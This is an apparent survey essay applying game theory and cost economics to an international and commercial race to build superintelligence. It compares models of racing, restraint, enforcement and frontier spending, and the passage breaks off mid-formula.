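Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, a player who gives up a €1 chip gets back only €0.20 while the whole group gets €2, so the players are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

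With these payoffs, giving up a €1 chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the range in a second experiment and found a sharp divide between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided the catastrophe, and wide ones, where they almost never did.

The catastrophe also has to be likely enough for restraint to make sense. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each player €40 and each group of six players ten rounds to collect €120. If a group fell short, its members faced a known risk of losing whatever they had left. Five of ten groups succeeded when that risk was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent. If the group reached the target, a player who had paid a fair share kept €20. If nobody paid, a player could expect to keep only €4 at the highest risk but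 €36 at the lowest, so keeping the money was the better choice for players facing a 10 percent risk.

### How much risk is too much

The simplest AI version has two states that each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds alone keeps control of its system with probability 1 − q and wins a prize W. With probability q it loses control, and both states suffer a disaster D. The lone builder can expect

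(1 − q)W − qD,

which is more than 0 only if

q < W/(W + D).

If the disaster would be as bad as the prize is good, building alone is worthwhile as long as the risk of disaster is below 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if the disaster would be nine times as bad.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an unreviewed forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses this argument to reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. The post assumes that a state loses W if its rival builds a system and controls it. It also assumes that if both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and that the first system decides the outcome for everyone. The table shows the payoffs for W = 10 and D = 90.

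| Risk of disaster (q) | Build alone (T) | Neither builds (R) | Both build (P) | Only the rival builds (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | Borderline |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

At a 5 percent risk, each state builds regardless of what the other does. At 20 percent, neither wants to build if the other holds back. But P is higher than S in every row, so a state does better by building if its rival builds. The world already faces the risk in that case, and building gives the state an even chance of winning. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium even when the risk is well above the threshold. According to the post, an agreement needs verification and assurance more than enforcement.

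How much assurance a state needs depends on how far the risk is above the threshold. With these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

(1 − q)W / qD.

That is 44 percent when q is 20 percent, 63 percent when q is 15 percent, and nearly 100 percent when q is just over 10 percent. A government only just worried enough to prefer restraint would still race if it even slightly doubted that its rival would hold back.

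The post points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't building. But the worse losing would be, the more assurance a state needs. If the harm from losing were 30 instead of 10, a state facing a 20 percent risk would have to be 62 percent sure that its rival isn't building, instead of 44 percent.

Racing remains an equilibrium here only because a second builder adds no danger. If each system instead had an independent 20 percent risk of causing the disaster, two builders would create a 36 percent risk, and P would fall from −18 to −32.4, below the −26 a state gets by staying out. Each state would then hold back even if the other built, as in the harmony game. When D is nine times W, this happens once each system's risk exceeds about 11 percent, so the stag hunt almost disappears. The post's author accepts in a comment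 that the result changes if the loser's system can also cause the disaster. A second builder adds little risk if the first superintelligence can block all later ones, but it could add a lot if two arrive close together.

The value of winning is just as uncertain. A reader of the post objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to cure aging, and might therefore value it about as much as survival. That would move the threshold for restraint toward a 50 percent risk of disaster. The post reports that Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, have each put the risk at 10 percent or more. A 10 percent risk would make restraint attractive to someone who considers the disaster more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but not to someone who thinks the two are about equal.

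### RAND's two worlds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar dividing line with different assumptions in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and that each chooses a steady or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance of being first is only x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

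A country that accelerates alone gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the better chance of coming first is worth 2. If c is 1, a country gains by accelerating, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, a country does better by staying steady as long as its rival does. But if its rival accelerates, a country gains 2 by accelerating too, whatever c is, because the rival has already imposed c on both.

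Abraham and colleagues place the United States and China in the prisoner's dilemma of their report's title if both governments believe that the benefits of being first in the race outweigh the risks, and in a coordination game if both believe the opposite.

They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can work even when c is only 1. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and both paces are equally profitable until then. A country that breaks an agreement gets a one-round head start, which is worth 0.2 (a 10 percent chance of gaining 2). But it also starts a race that will leave it worse off by 1 when AGI arrives, so it does better by keeping the agreement. The calculation changes if a faster pace is more profitable before AGI arrives, or if slow detection gives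 the defector a head start of many rounds.

### Leaders and laggards

The states in these models are equally capable. *Racing to the Precipice* (*AI & Society*, 2016), an early formal model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, lets teams differ in capability, so one can lead. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

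If two teams know each other's capability, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The laggard could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under s − Δ, and would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it let the leader win, it would get s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore sets s at Δ/e, the highest level at which the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. With a lead of 0.25, the risk of disaster is 75 percent if enmity is total (e = 1) and 50 percent if e is 0.5.

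Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger tends to grow when teams know more about one another's progress, and that adding teams can increase it. But they assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a total enemy, so their model leaves out the strongest reason for restraint.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, disaster can be much worse than defeat. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster is a loss of C, which can be any size. A state that races runs a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, while a state that pauses runs none. The 15 percent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. Even if both states pause, one of them still wins the prize in the end, so restraint is more attractive than in the W/(W + D) calculation, where a joint pause leaves both with nothing.

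The paper identifies four possible situations, which it calls Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which even a modest lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In the last column, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Situation | Stable outcome | Two equal states | One state ahead |
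|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

In Subversion, the leader has little reason to race because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause, but 38 percent if it races while the leader pauses. An agreement that suits the leading state may therefore not suit the state behind it, even if both fear the same disaster equally.

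Sharing the benefits makes the laggard more willing to stop racing. If the loser of a safe contest received 30 percent of the winner's payoff, the laggard in the table would stop racing once C passed 2.2 instead of 3.6. Uncertainty about who would win a race also helps, because it makes racing less likely to be worthwhile.

The paper argues that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since November 2023. These are weak evidence of how a government would choose between safety and supremacy. An institute costs little, and a government can found one while encouraging its companies to develop AI faster.

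### Once the race has begun

In a draft paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that the size of the disaster stops mattering once a race is under way. In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI gets the prize if the system is safe, while a state that waits gets little or nothing. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer equally, so the disaster lowers the payoffs from deploying and waiting by the same amount and cancels out when a state compares them.

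In the earlier case, with a prize of 10, a disaster of 90 and a risk of 20 percent, suppose deployment costs 2. Going first is then worth −12 and waiting is worth −18, so a rational state deploys even though it expects a net loss. It would do the same if the disaster were 900. Tan calls the range of cases in which this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as the disaster gets worse.

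Tan attributes his difference from the RAND report to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider countries deciding whether to start a race, while he considers countries already in one. His result comes from the same comparison of P with S that favored racing in every row of the first AI table. That result holds only if the rival will soon deploy an equally dangerous system whatever the first state does. If waiting can lead the rival to wait too, the disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison.

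Fudenberg and Koh examine that possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (working paper, September 24, 2026). In their model, two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to a full race (1). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, but once either firm gets ahead, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

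The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing brings disaster closer. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is the only equilibrium. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

These cutoffs follow from what a firm gives up by slowing down. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. When both firms race, each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Joint restraint is worthwhile only if the danger outweighs this extra growth. A firm whose rival always races gives up more by slowing, because it loses its own extra progress while its rival still advances. But the danger depends on the more capable firm, so a leader that slows down temporarily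 reduces it. When the hazard is high enough, the leader benefits from slowing even if its rival never does.

In one example, the hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs. A firm that is slightly ahead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows as well, both remain safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. Waiting to see whether the rival will slow reduces the leader's profit by only about 1.5 percent, but that still makes racing the better choice against a rival that never slows.

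Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm gives up less by keeping to a safe pace. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in this example, the cutoffs would halve to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing would be the only equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader may race forever even where pacing is otherwise an equilibrium, because safety would take too long to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how far safety has advanced. They think their results may apply to the United States and China, and note that developers who cared about harm to society as well as lost profits would find restraint easier.

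### Aschenbrenner and his critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an agreement on superintelligence would not last. He thought a lag of a few months could become permanent, so each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him calling such arms control "extremely unstable" and asking how the climate treaties have gone, since he considers climate a far easier problem.

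The post also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A state can keep nuclear weapons without firing them and still retaliate if attacked. In the scenario that safety advocates fear, building AGI and using it are the same act, so a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the risk of disaster is well above 50 percent. Under the W/(W + D) formula, this is true only if the disaster is no worse than the prize is good. But his point about retaliation still explains why a state that keeps an agreement may need to be very sure of its rival.

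In *The Manhattan Trap*, also a preprint, Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence could give its owner decisive military power, but they argue that this makes a race self-defeating. A rival that expects to be dominated has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes, and rushing makes developers more likely to lose control of the system. Even a successful project could concentrate enough power to threaten democracy in the winning state. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

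A risk of war can make restraint the better choice even when the technical risk is low. In the earlier table, a lone builder facing a 5 percent risk of disaster had an expected payoff of 5. Suppose there is also a 15 percent chance that its rival starts a war, which would end the project and leave the builder with a payoff of −40. Its expected payoff is then 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 40, or −1.75, so it would rather hold back if its rival also holds back.

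*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions both the costs and the benefits of winning. The preprint version starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which a side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the dangers of a race. Solving the technical problem of control would remove only one of these dangers. Someone could still misuse a controllable system or start a preventive war over it, and societies might gradually hand over power to AI systems or break down under a series of rapid changes.

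They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first state to develop AGI may not dominate the others. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could shorten it by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centers. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon similarly doubts that AGI would enable a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or defend itself perfectly against one. If he is right, even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade such a rival, so it would gain less from winning the race than Aschenbrenner supposes.

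Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their revised payoffs show only that it is not always better than holding back. Both choices are worth 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. A state therefore never does worse by racing and sometimes does better. Their argument works only if racing carries a larger loss, which they consider possible because extinction may be much worse than defeat, or if something changes what the rival does.

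Cooperation could discourage states from racing to build superintelligence, and deterrence might too. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. The threat would lower the expected payoff from racing alone. But it could also lead to war if a state attacked the wrong data center or had no option short of missiles, and better algorithms might eventually make large data centers unnecessary.

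Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In July 2025, they didn't believe the United States and China were yet in a full race to AGI. Their case for restraint is therefore strongest before either government has committed to racing. Aschenbrenner's critics have good reasons to doubt that a state would gain by breaking an agreement. Their answer to the fear that the other side will break it anyway is weaker, because it depends on whether each state can see what the other is doing.

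### When the two states disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* both assume that the two states perceive the same danger, and leave differing beliefs to future work. The assumption matters a great deal because one optimistic government can be enough to start a race. If W = 10 and D = 90, as before, and one government puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, the optimistic government builds whether or not its rival does. The worried government expects this and builds too, because by its own estimate racing is worth −18 and standing aside −26.

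Even the optimist expects to be better off if neither state builds, since it values a joint race at −4.5. It would gain from a binding agreement but would break a voluntary one, because it expects to gain 5 by building alone. A penalty worth more than 5 would keep it in the agreement. The two governments can therefore reach a deal without agreeing about the danger, but they need the kind of enforcement that a prisoner's dilemma requires. Evidence that raised the optimist's estimate of the danger above 10 percent would make the penalty unnecessary, though each state would still need assurance that the other wouldn't build.

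Two worried governments can also fail to show restraint if each thinks the other is not worried. If both put the risk at 20 percent, each should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. A government that privately fears AI but talks in public only about winning makes it harder for its rival to believe that it will hold back. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller makes the related point that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

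Each government may also think its own project is safer. Suppose both believe that their own system would carry a 15 percent risk and the rival's a 25 percent risk. Each would then have to be 71 percent sure of the other's restraint, compared with 63 percent if it expected a 15 percent risk from either system. In Tan's model, where the race has already begun, this belief adds a "saviour premium" to the value of going first. The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the two risks, or 9 in this example. Greater fear of disaster then makes each state hurry more, because each believes it is protecting the world from the other.

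### Many small steps

All the calculations with W and D treat superintelligence as a single project that a state either builds or does not. In practice, developers build one system at a time, and nobody knows which one will be dangerous. This resembles the experiment in which the players didn't know where the threshold was.

Suppose each new system carries a 1 percent risk of a disaster that would cause a loss of 90, and gives a state that builds it alone an advantage worth 1. Building alone is worthwhile up to a risk of 1/(1 + 90), or about 1.1 percent, so each step is a prisoner's dilemma and both states take it. After 70 steps, the chance that disaster has struck is about 50 percent. If the same 70 steps were a single project with a prize of 70, building alone would be worthwhile only up to a risk of 44 percent, so the states would be in a stag hunt. They could agree not to attempt the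 single project and still complete the same 70 steps one at a time.

A treaty could set its own threshold, for example by limiting the computing power a developer may use to train one system. This would give governments something definite to coordinate on, but it would not reproduce the incentive that worked in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where players knew they would lose €15 if the pool fell even one chip short. A state that slightly exceeded the computing limit would probably suffer no disaster, so the other states would have to penalize it themselves.

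## How rising frontier costs change the gain from defecting

An agreement that limits AI development has to make exceeding the limit unprofitable, which depends partly on what exceeding it costs. The frontier has become far more expensive to reach. If nothing else changes, this makes it less attractive to break the agreement by developing faster, because a state or company that does so has to pay for more chips, power and staff. In a climate treaty, higher costs increase the temptation to defect, because a defector avoids the cost of cutting emissions.

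### When breaking restraint pays

Suppose two developers have agreed to hold back. Breaking the agreement pays if

Δp · W > Δc + F.

Here Δp is the rise in the defector's chance of winning, Δc is the extra cost of going faster, and F is the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it). The prize, W, is the difference between winning and losing, so it includes whatever a loser would forfeit. The added risk of disaster also belongs on the right-hand side, but leaving it out makes the effect of money easier to see.

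The numbers in the table are only illustrative. Defecting raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and there is no penalty.

| Case | Prize | Value of the better chance | Extra cost | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Cost doubles | 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Cost triples | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Cost and prize both double | 200 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

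Initially, an expected penalty of 20 is enough to prevent defection. If the extra cost doubles and the prize stays the same, a penalty of 10 is enough, but if both double, the penalty has to be 40. Defecting can become more attractive even if the prize grows more slowly than the extra cost. When the extra cost doubles from 10 to 20, the gain exceeds its original 20 once the prize passes 133. The prize has to grow faster if defecting was barely profitable at first. If the extra cost had started at 25 and doubled to 50, the prize would have had to rise above 183 to increase the gain.

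The extra cost of defecting is smaller than the full cost of frontier development. A developer that keeps the agreement still runs data centers and pays its staff, so the cost of defecting includes only the spending it would avoid by keeping the agreement.

### What the frontier costs

Training OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, cost about $50,000. GPT-3 cost $2.1 million a year later, and GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $41 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes these estimates from Epoch AI's database. It also quotes a 2024 forecast that models trained that year would cost about $1 billion each and the next generation about $10 billion.

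The cost of a single training run has risen more slowly than that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the same database to put the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which means the cost has doubled about once a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that it was growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and only the best-funded organizations could afford them.

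These estimates include only the share of the chips' cost that corresponds to the part of their working life used by a training run, but someone has to buy the chips first. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it. Developers also spend far more on research than on the final training run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

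Anthropic's total spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

The largest cloud companies spend even more on buildings and equipment. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their combined capital spending as $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, with a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Analysts repeatedly underestimated the increase. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026).

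Capital spending overstates the cost of reaching the frontier, because most AI computing power probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that mixing venture capital, company investment and public research money, which are different categories, can make AI spending look more exceptional than it is. Still, the cost has risen by every measure here, so the extra cost of a faster pace has probably risen too. If the gain from defecting has grown anyway, something other than this cost must have changed.

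### A prize that grows with the investment

The financial reward for building frontier AI may be growing faster than the cost. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That figure fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, so revenue doesn't always grow faster than computing costs.

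Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer gains by being ahead, because a developer that falls behind still has customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and attributes its disappointing growth partly to models weaker than its rivals'. Revenue still rose 45 percent from the previous quarter. Falling behind for a few months therefore cost Anthropic some growth, but much less than its whole business.

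Companies' decisions depend on the prize they expect, which may be larger. In April 2026, after four technology companies had raised their combined spending plans to as much as $725 billion, the analyst Lee Sustar wrote that they kept making such bets because the potential payoff of AI leadership seemed so high (quoted in Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*). If he is right, spending has risen because companies expect a larger prize, and the high cost would be a sign of stronger temptation to defect rather than its cause.

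Some of the spending is defensive. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. Fear of these losses raises W even if winning brings no new income. It could also lead every company to spend heavily without changing their relative positions, which would lower their returns.

Part of the gain for governments is military and political, which these figures don't measure. Leading states can also bear the cost more easily. Even $777 billion is less than 1 percent of world output, which was $118 trillion in 2025. A few hundred billion dollars will probably not deter a government that believes the first superintelligent system would decide the balance of power.

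### Fewer rivals able to respond

A high cost could also increase the gain from defecting by stopping rivals from catching up. Suppose a rival normally notices a defection and speeds up too, which reduces the defector's added chance of winning from 30 percentage points to 10. With a prize of 100 and an extra cost of 10, the defector gains nothing. If the cost doubles and the rival can no longer afford to respond, the defector keeps the full 30 points and gains 30 − 20 = 10.

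Racing is worthwhile for a leader only if its rival is a serious threat but short of money. A leader that already has a 90 percent chance of winning can add at most 10 percentage points by racing, which would be worth less than the doubled cost.

High costs concentrate development among fewer companies. Epoch AI estimates that five developers made up the frontier in computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might become unable to afford a purely commercial race. But the Chinese government could pay if it considered the race important enough, so rising costs are much more likely to force out smaller companies and states than either leading state. Having fewer developers also makes it easier to identify and monitor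 everyone who has to keep an agreement.

### Sunk spending and debt

If a developer has promised to pay for computing power whether or not it uses it, slowing down doesn't save that money. In the case where the extra cost has doubled to 20, suppose the developer has already committed to paying 15 of that. Defecting then adds only 5 to its costs and brings a gain of 25, more than the original 20. High frontier costs can therefore deter a developer before it signs the contracts but do little to restrain it afterwards.

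Most of Anthropic's commitments are of this kind. In September 2026 the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80 percent of this was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Most of the remainder was an agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, that Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's later prospectus listed $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half due through 2030. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment was delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue.

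The owner of a data center also needs steady revenue to recover its cost. Under the test in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, each year's revenue has to cover the wear on the equipment, the running costs and a return on the money invested. If Epoch AI's $38 billion data center lasts five years and capital costs 10 percent a year, the wear comes to $7.6 billion a year, the running costs to $0.9 billion and the return to $3.8 billion, for a total of $12.3 billion. If the center stood idle for a year, the owner would avoid only the $0.9 billion in running costs.

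But developers that pause work on stronger models can still use their chips. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had, and serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, so it could move chips from research to customers. A developer that paused alone might lose those customers to a better model, but if all developers paused, none could use a new model to win customers from the others. Sunk spending is therefore a much stronger reason not to pause alone than to reject a joint pause. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

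Debt can distort the decision further, because lenders bear part of the loss if a gamble fails. Suppose a company owes 60. If it pauses, it will be worth 50, and its lenders will take everything. If it races, it has a 30 percent chance of being worth 100 and will otherwise be worth nothing. Racing lowers the company's expected value from 50 to 30, but its owners will prefer it because their expected payoff rises from zero to 12, a 30 percent chance of keeping the 40 left after repaying the debt.

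The largest technology companies are borrowing more, but they are far from that position. Epoch AI estimated that capital spending at five of them was growing about 70 percent a year and cash from their operations 23 percent, so spending was on course to exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $163 billion more in 2027 than their operations brought in. But seven large technology companies earned a combined net profit of about $142 billion in one quarter. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that lack of financing was unlikely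 to stop growth soon. Debt could become an important reason to race if AI revenue falls short of expectations, but there is little sign of that yet.

### Copying

The more a frontier model costs to develop, the more followers can save by copying it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. If a copy costs a fifth as much as the original, the follower saves 8 when the original cost 10 and 16 when it cost 20. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a case in which a small company distills a larger company's model and then undercuts its price. Users can benefit from having better models on the market, but the company that paid for the original loses part of its return.

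Developers can free ride on the leader's spending by copying its models, but this may not give them a reason to break an agreement. If every developer keeps to a pause, there is no new model to copy. Copying also reduces the leader's gain from defecting. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and defecting raises the leader's chance of winning it by 30 percentage points. If copiers take 40 of the prize, that increase is worth 18 to the leader instead of 30. If defecting costs an extra 20, the leader would lose 2 by defecting.

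The leader might respond by keeping its best models private, which would protect the prize and make its progress harder for others to see. Copying can also weaken an agreement that the follower never joined, because a member that slows down gives up income while the follower spends little to close the gap.

Frontier developers' losses from copying are uncertain. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint wrote that these probably included rival developers. But Quartz noted that the companies making such accusations had not released evidence of how much of China's recent progress came from distillation.

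Copying may also work poorly for the most valuable tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that a copied model learns the original's answers but not how it recovers from mistakes, which a model must do often in long tasks. Developers can also slow down accounts that appear to be collecting answers automatically. How quickly followers catch up affects their own prospects more than it affects the leader's decision to defect, unless they catch up so quickly that a lead is worth little.

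### Dearer computing and safety

As safety testing becomes more expensive, a developer can gain more by skipping it, even if the prize for winning stays the same. If the tests cost 5 and skipping them raises the chance of winning a prize of 100 by 10 percentage points, the developer saves 5 and adds 10 to its expected winnings, for a total gain of 15. If the cost of testing doubles along with other frontier costs, the total gain rises to 20.

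Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, combined this incentive with the cost of going faster in one model. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, and the winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster. Safety and performance depend on spending as follows:

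s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ) and p = B · Xₚ^β.

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, p is its performance, and Xₛ and Xₚ are the computing power it uses for safety and performance. A and B measure how productive that computing power is. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

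Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. A higher price leads developers to buy less computing power for both safety and performance. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster halves the amount it buys for each. If θ is 2, the lower performance makes the system so much easier to control that the chance rises to 85 percent. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety work outweighs this effect, and the chance falls to 77 percent.

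Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI, so we can't use the model to determine whether higher costs make the race safer. The price in the model is per unit of computing power, and that price has fallen over the long run. Frontier AI has become more expensive because developers buy much more computing power. If θ is high, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely even while total spending rises.

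The effect is different if only one developer gets cheaper computing power. A small subsidy can intensify the race and make disaster more likely. A very large one makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals become practically unable to compete and the subsidized developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. Jensen and colleagues note that this result depends on the prize for winning being fixed. If a more capable system is also worth more, even a developer without serious rivals has reason to neglect safety for performance. Subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival can also backfire, since the rival may cut back on safety to keep up.

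Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many sets of values but did not prove these results in general. The set of developers in the model is also fixed, so it can't show what happens when costs drive some of them out of the race.

### Three labs and a common speed limit

The size of the commercial prize matters a great deal in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November. Gan models a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Faster research ends the takeoff sooner and improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, but it leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

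Three racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months. Under a common rule that set the same research share for every lab, at the level best for the labs as a group, the takeoff would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent.

| Situation | Share of computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
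| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A lab slows down until one more month of delay would no longer reduce the danger enough to be worth it. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For racing labs, it is

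Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

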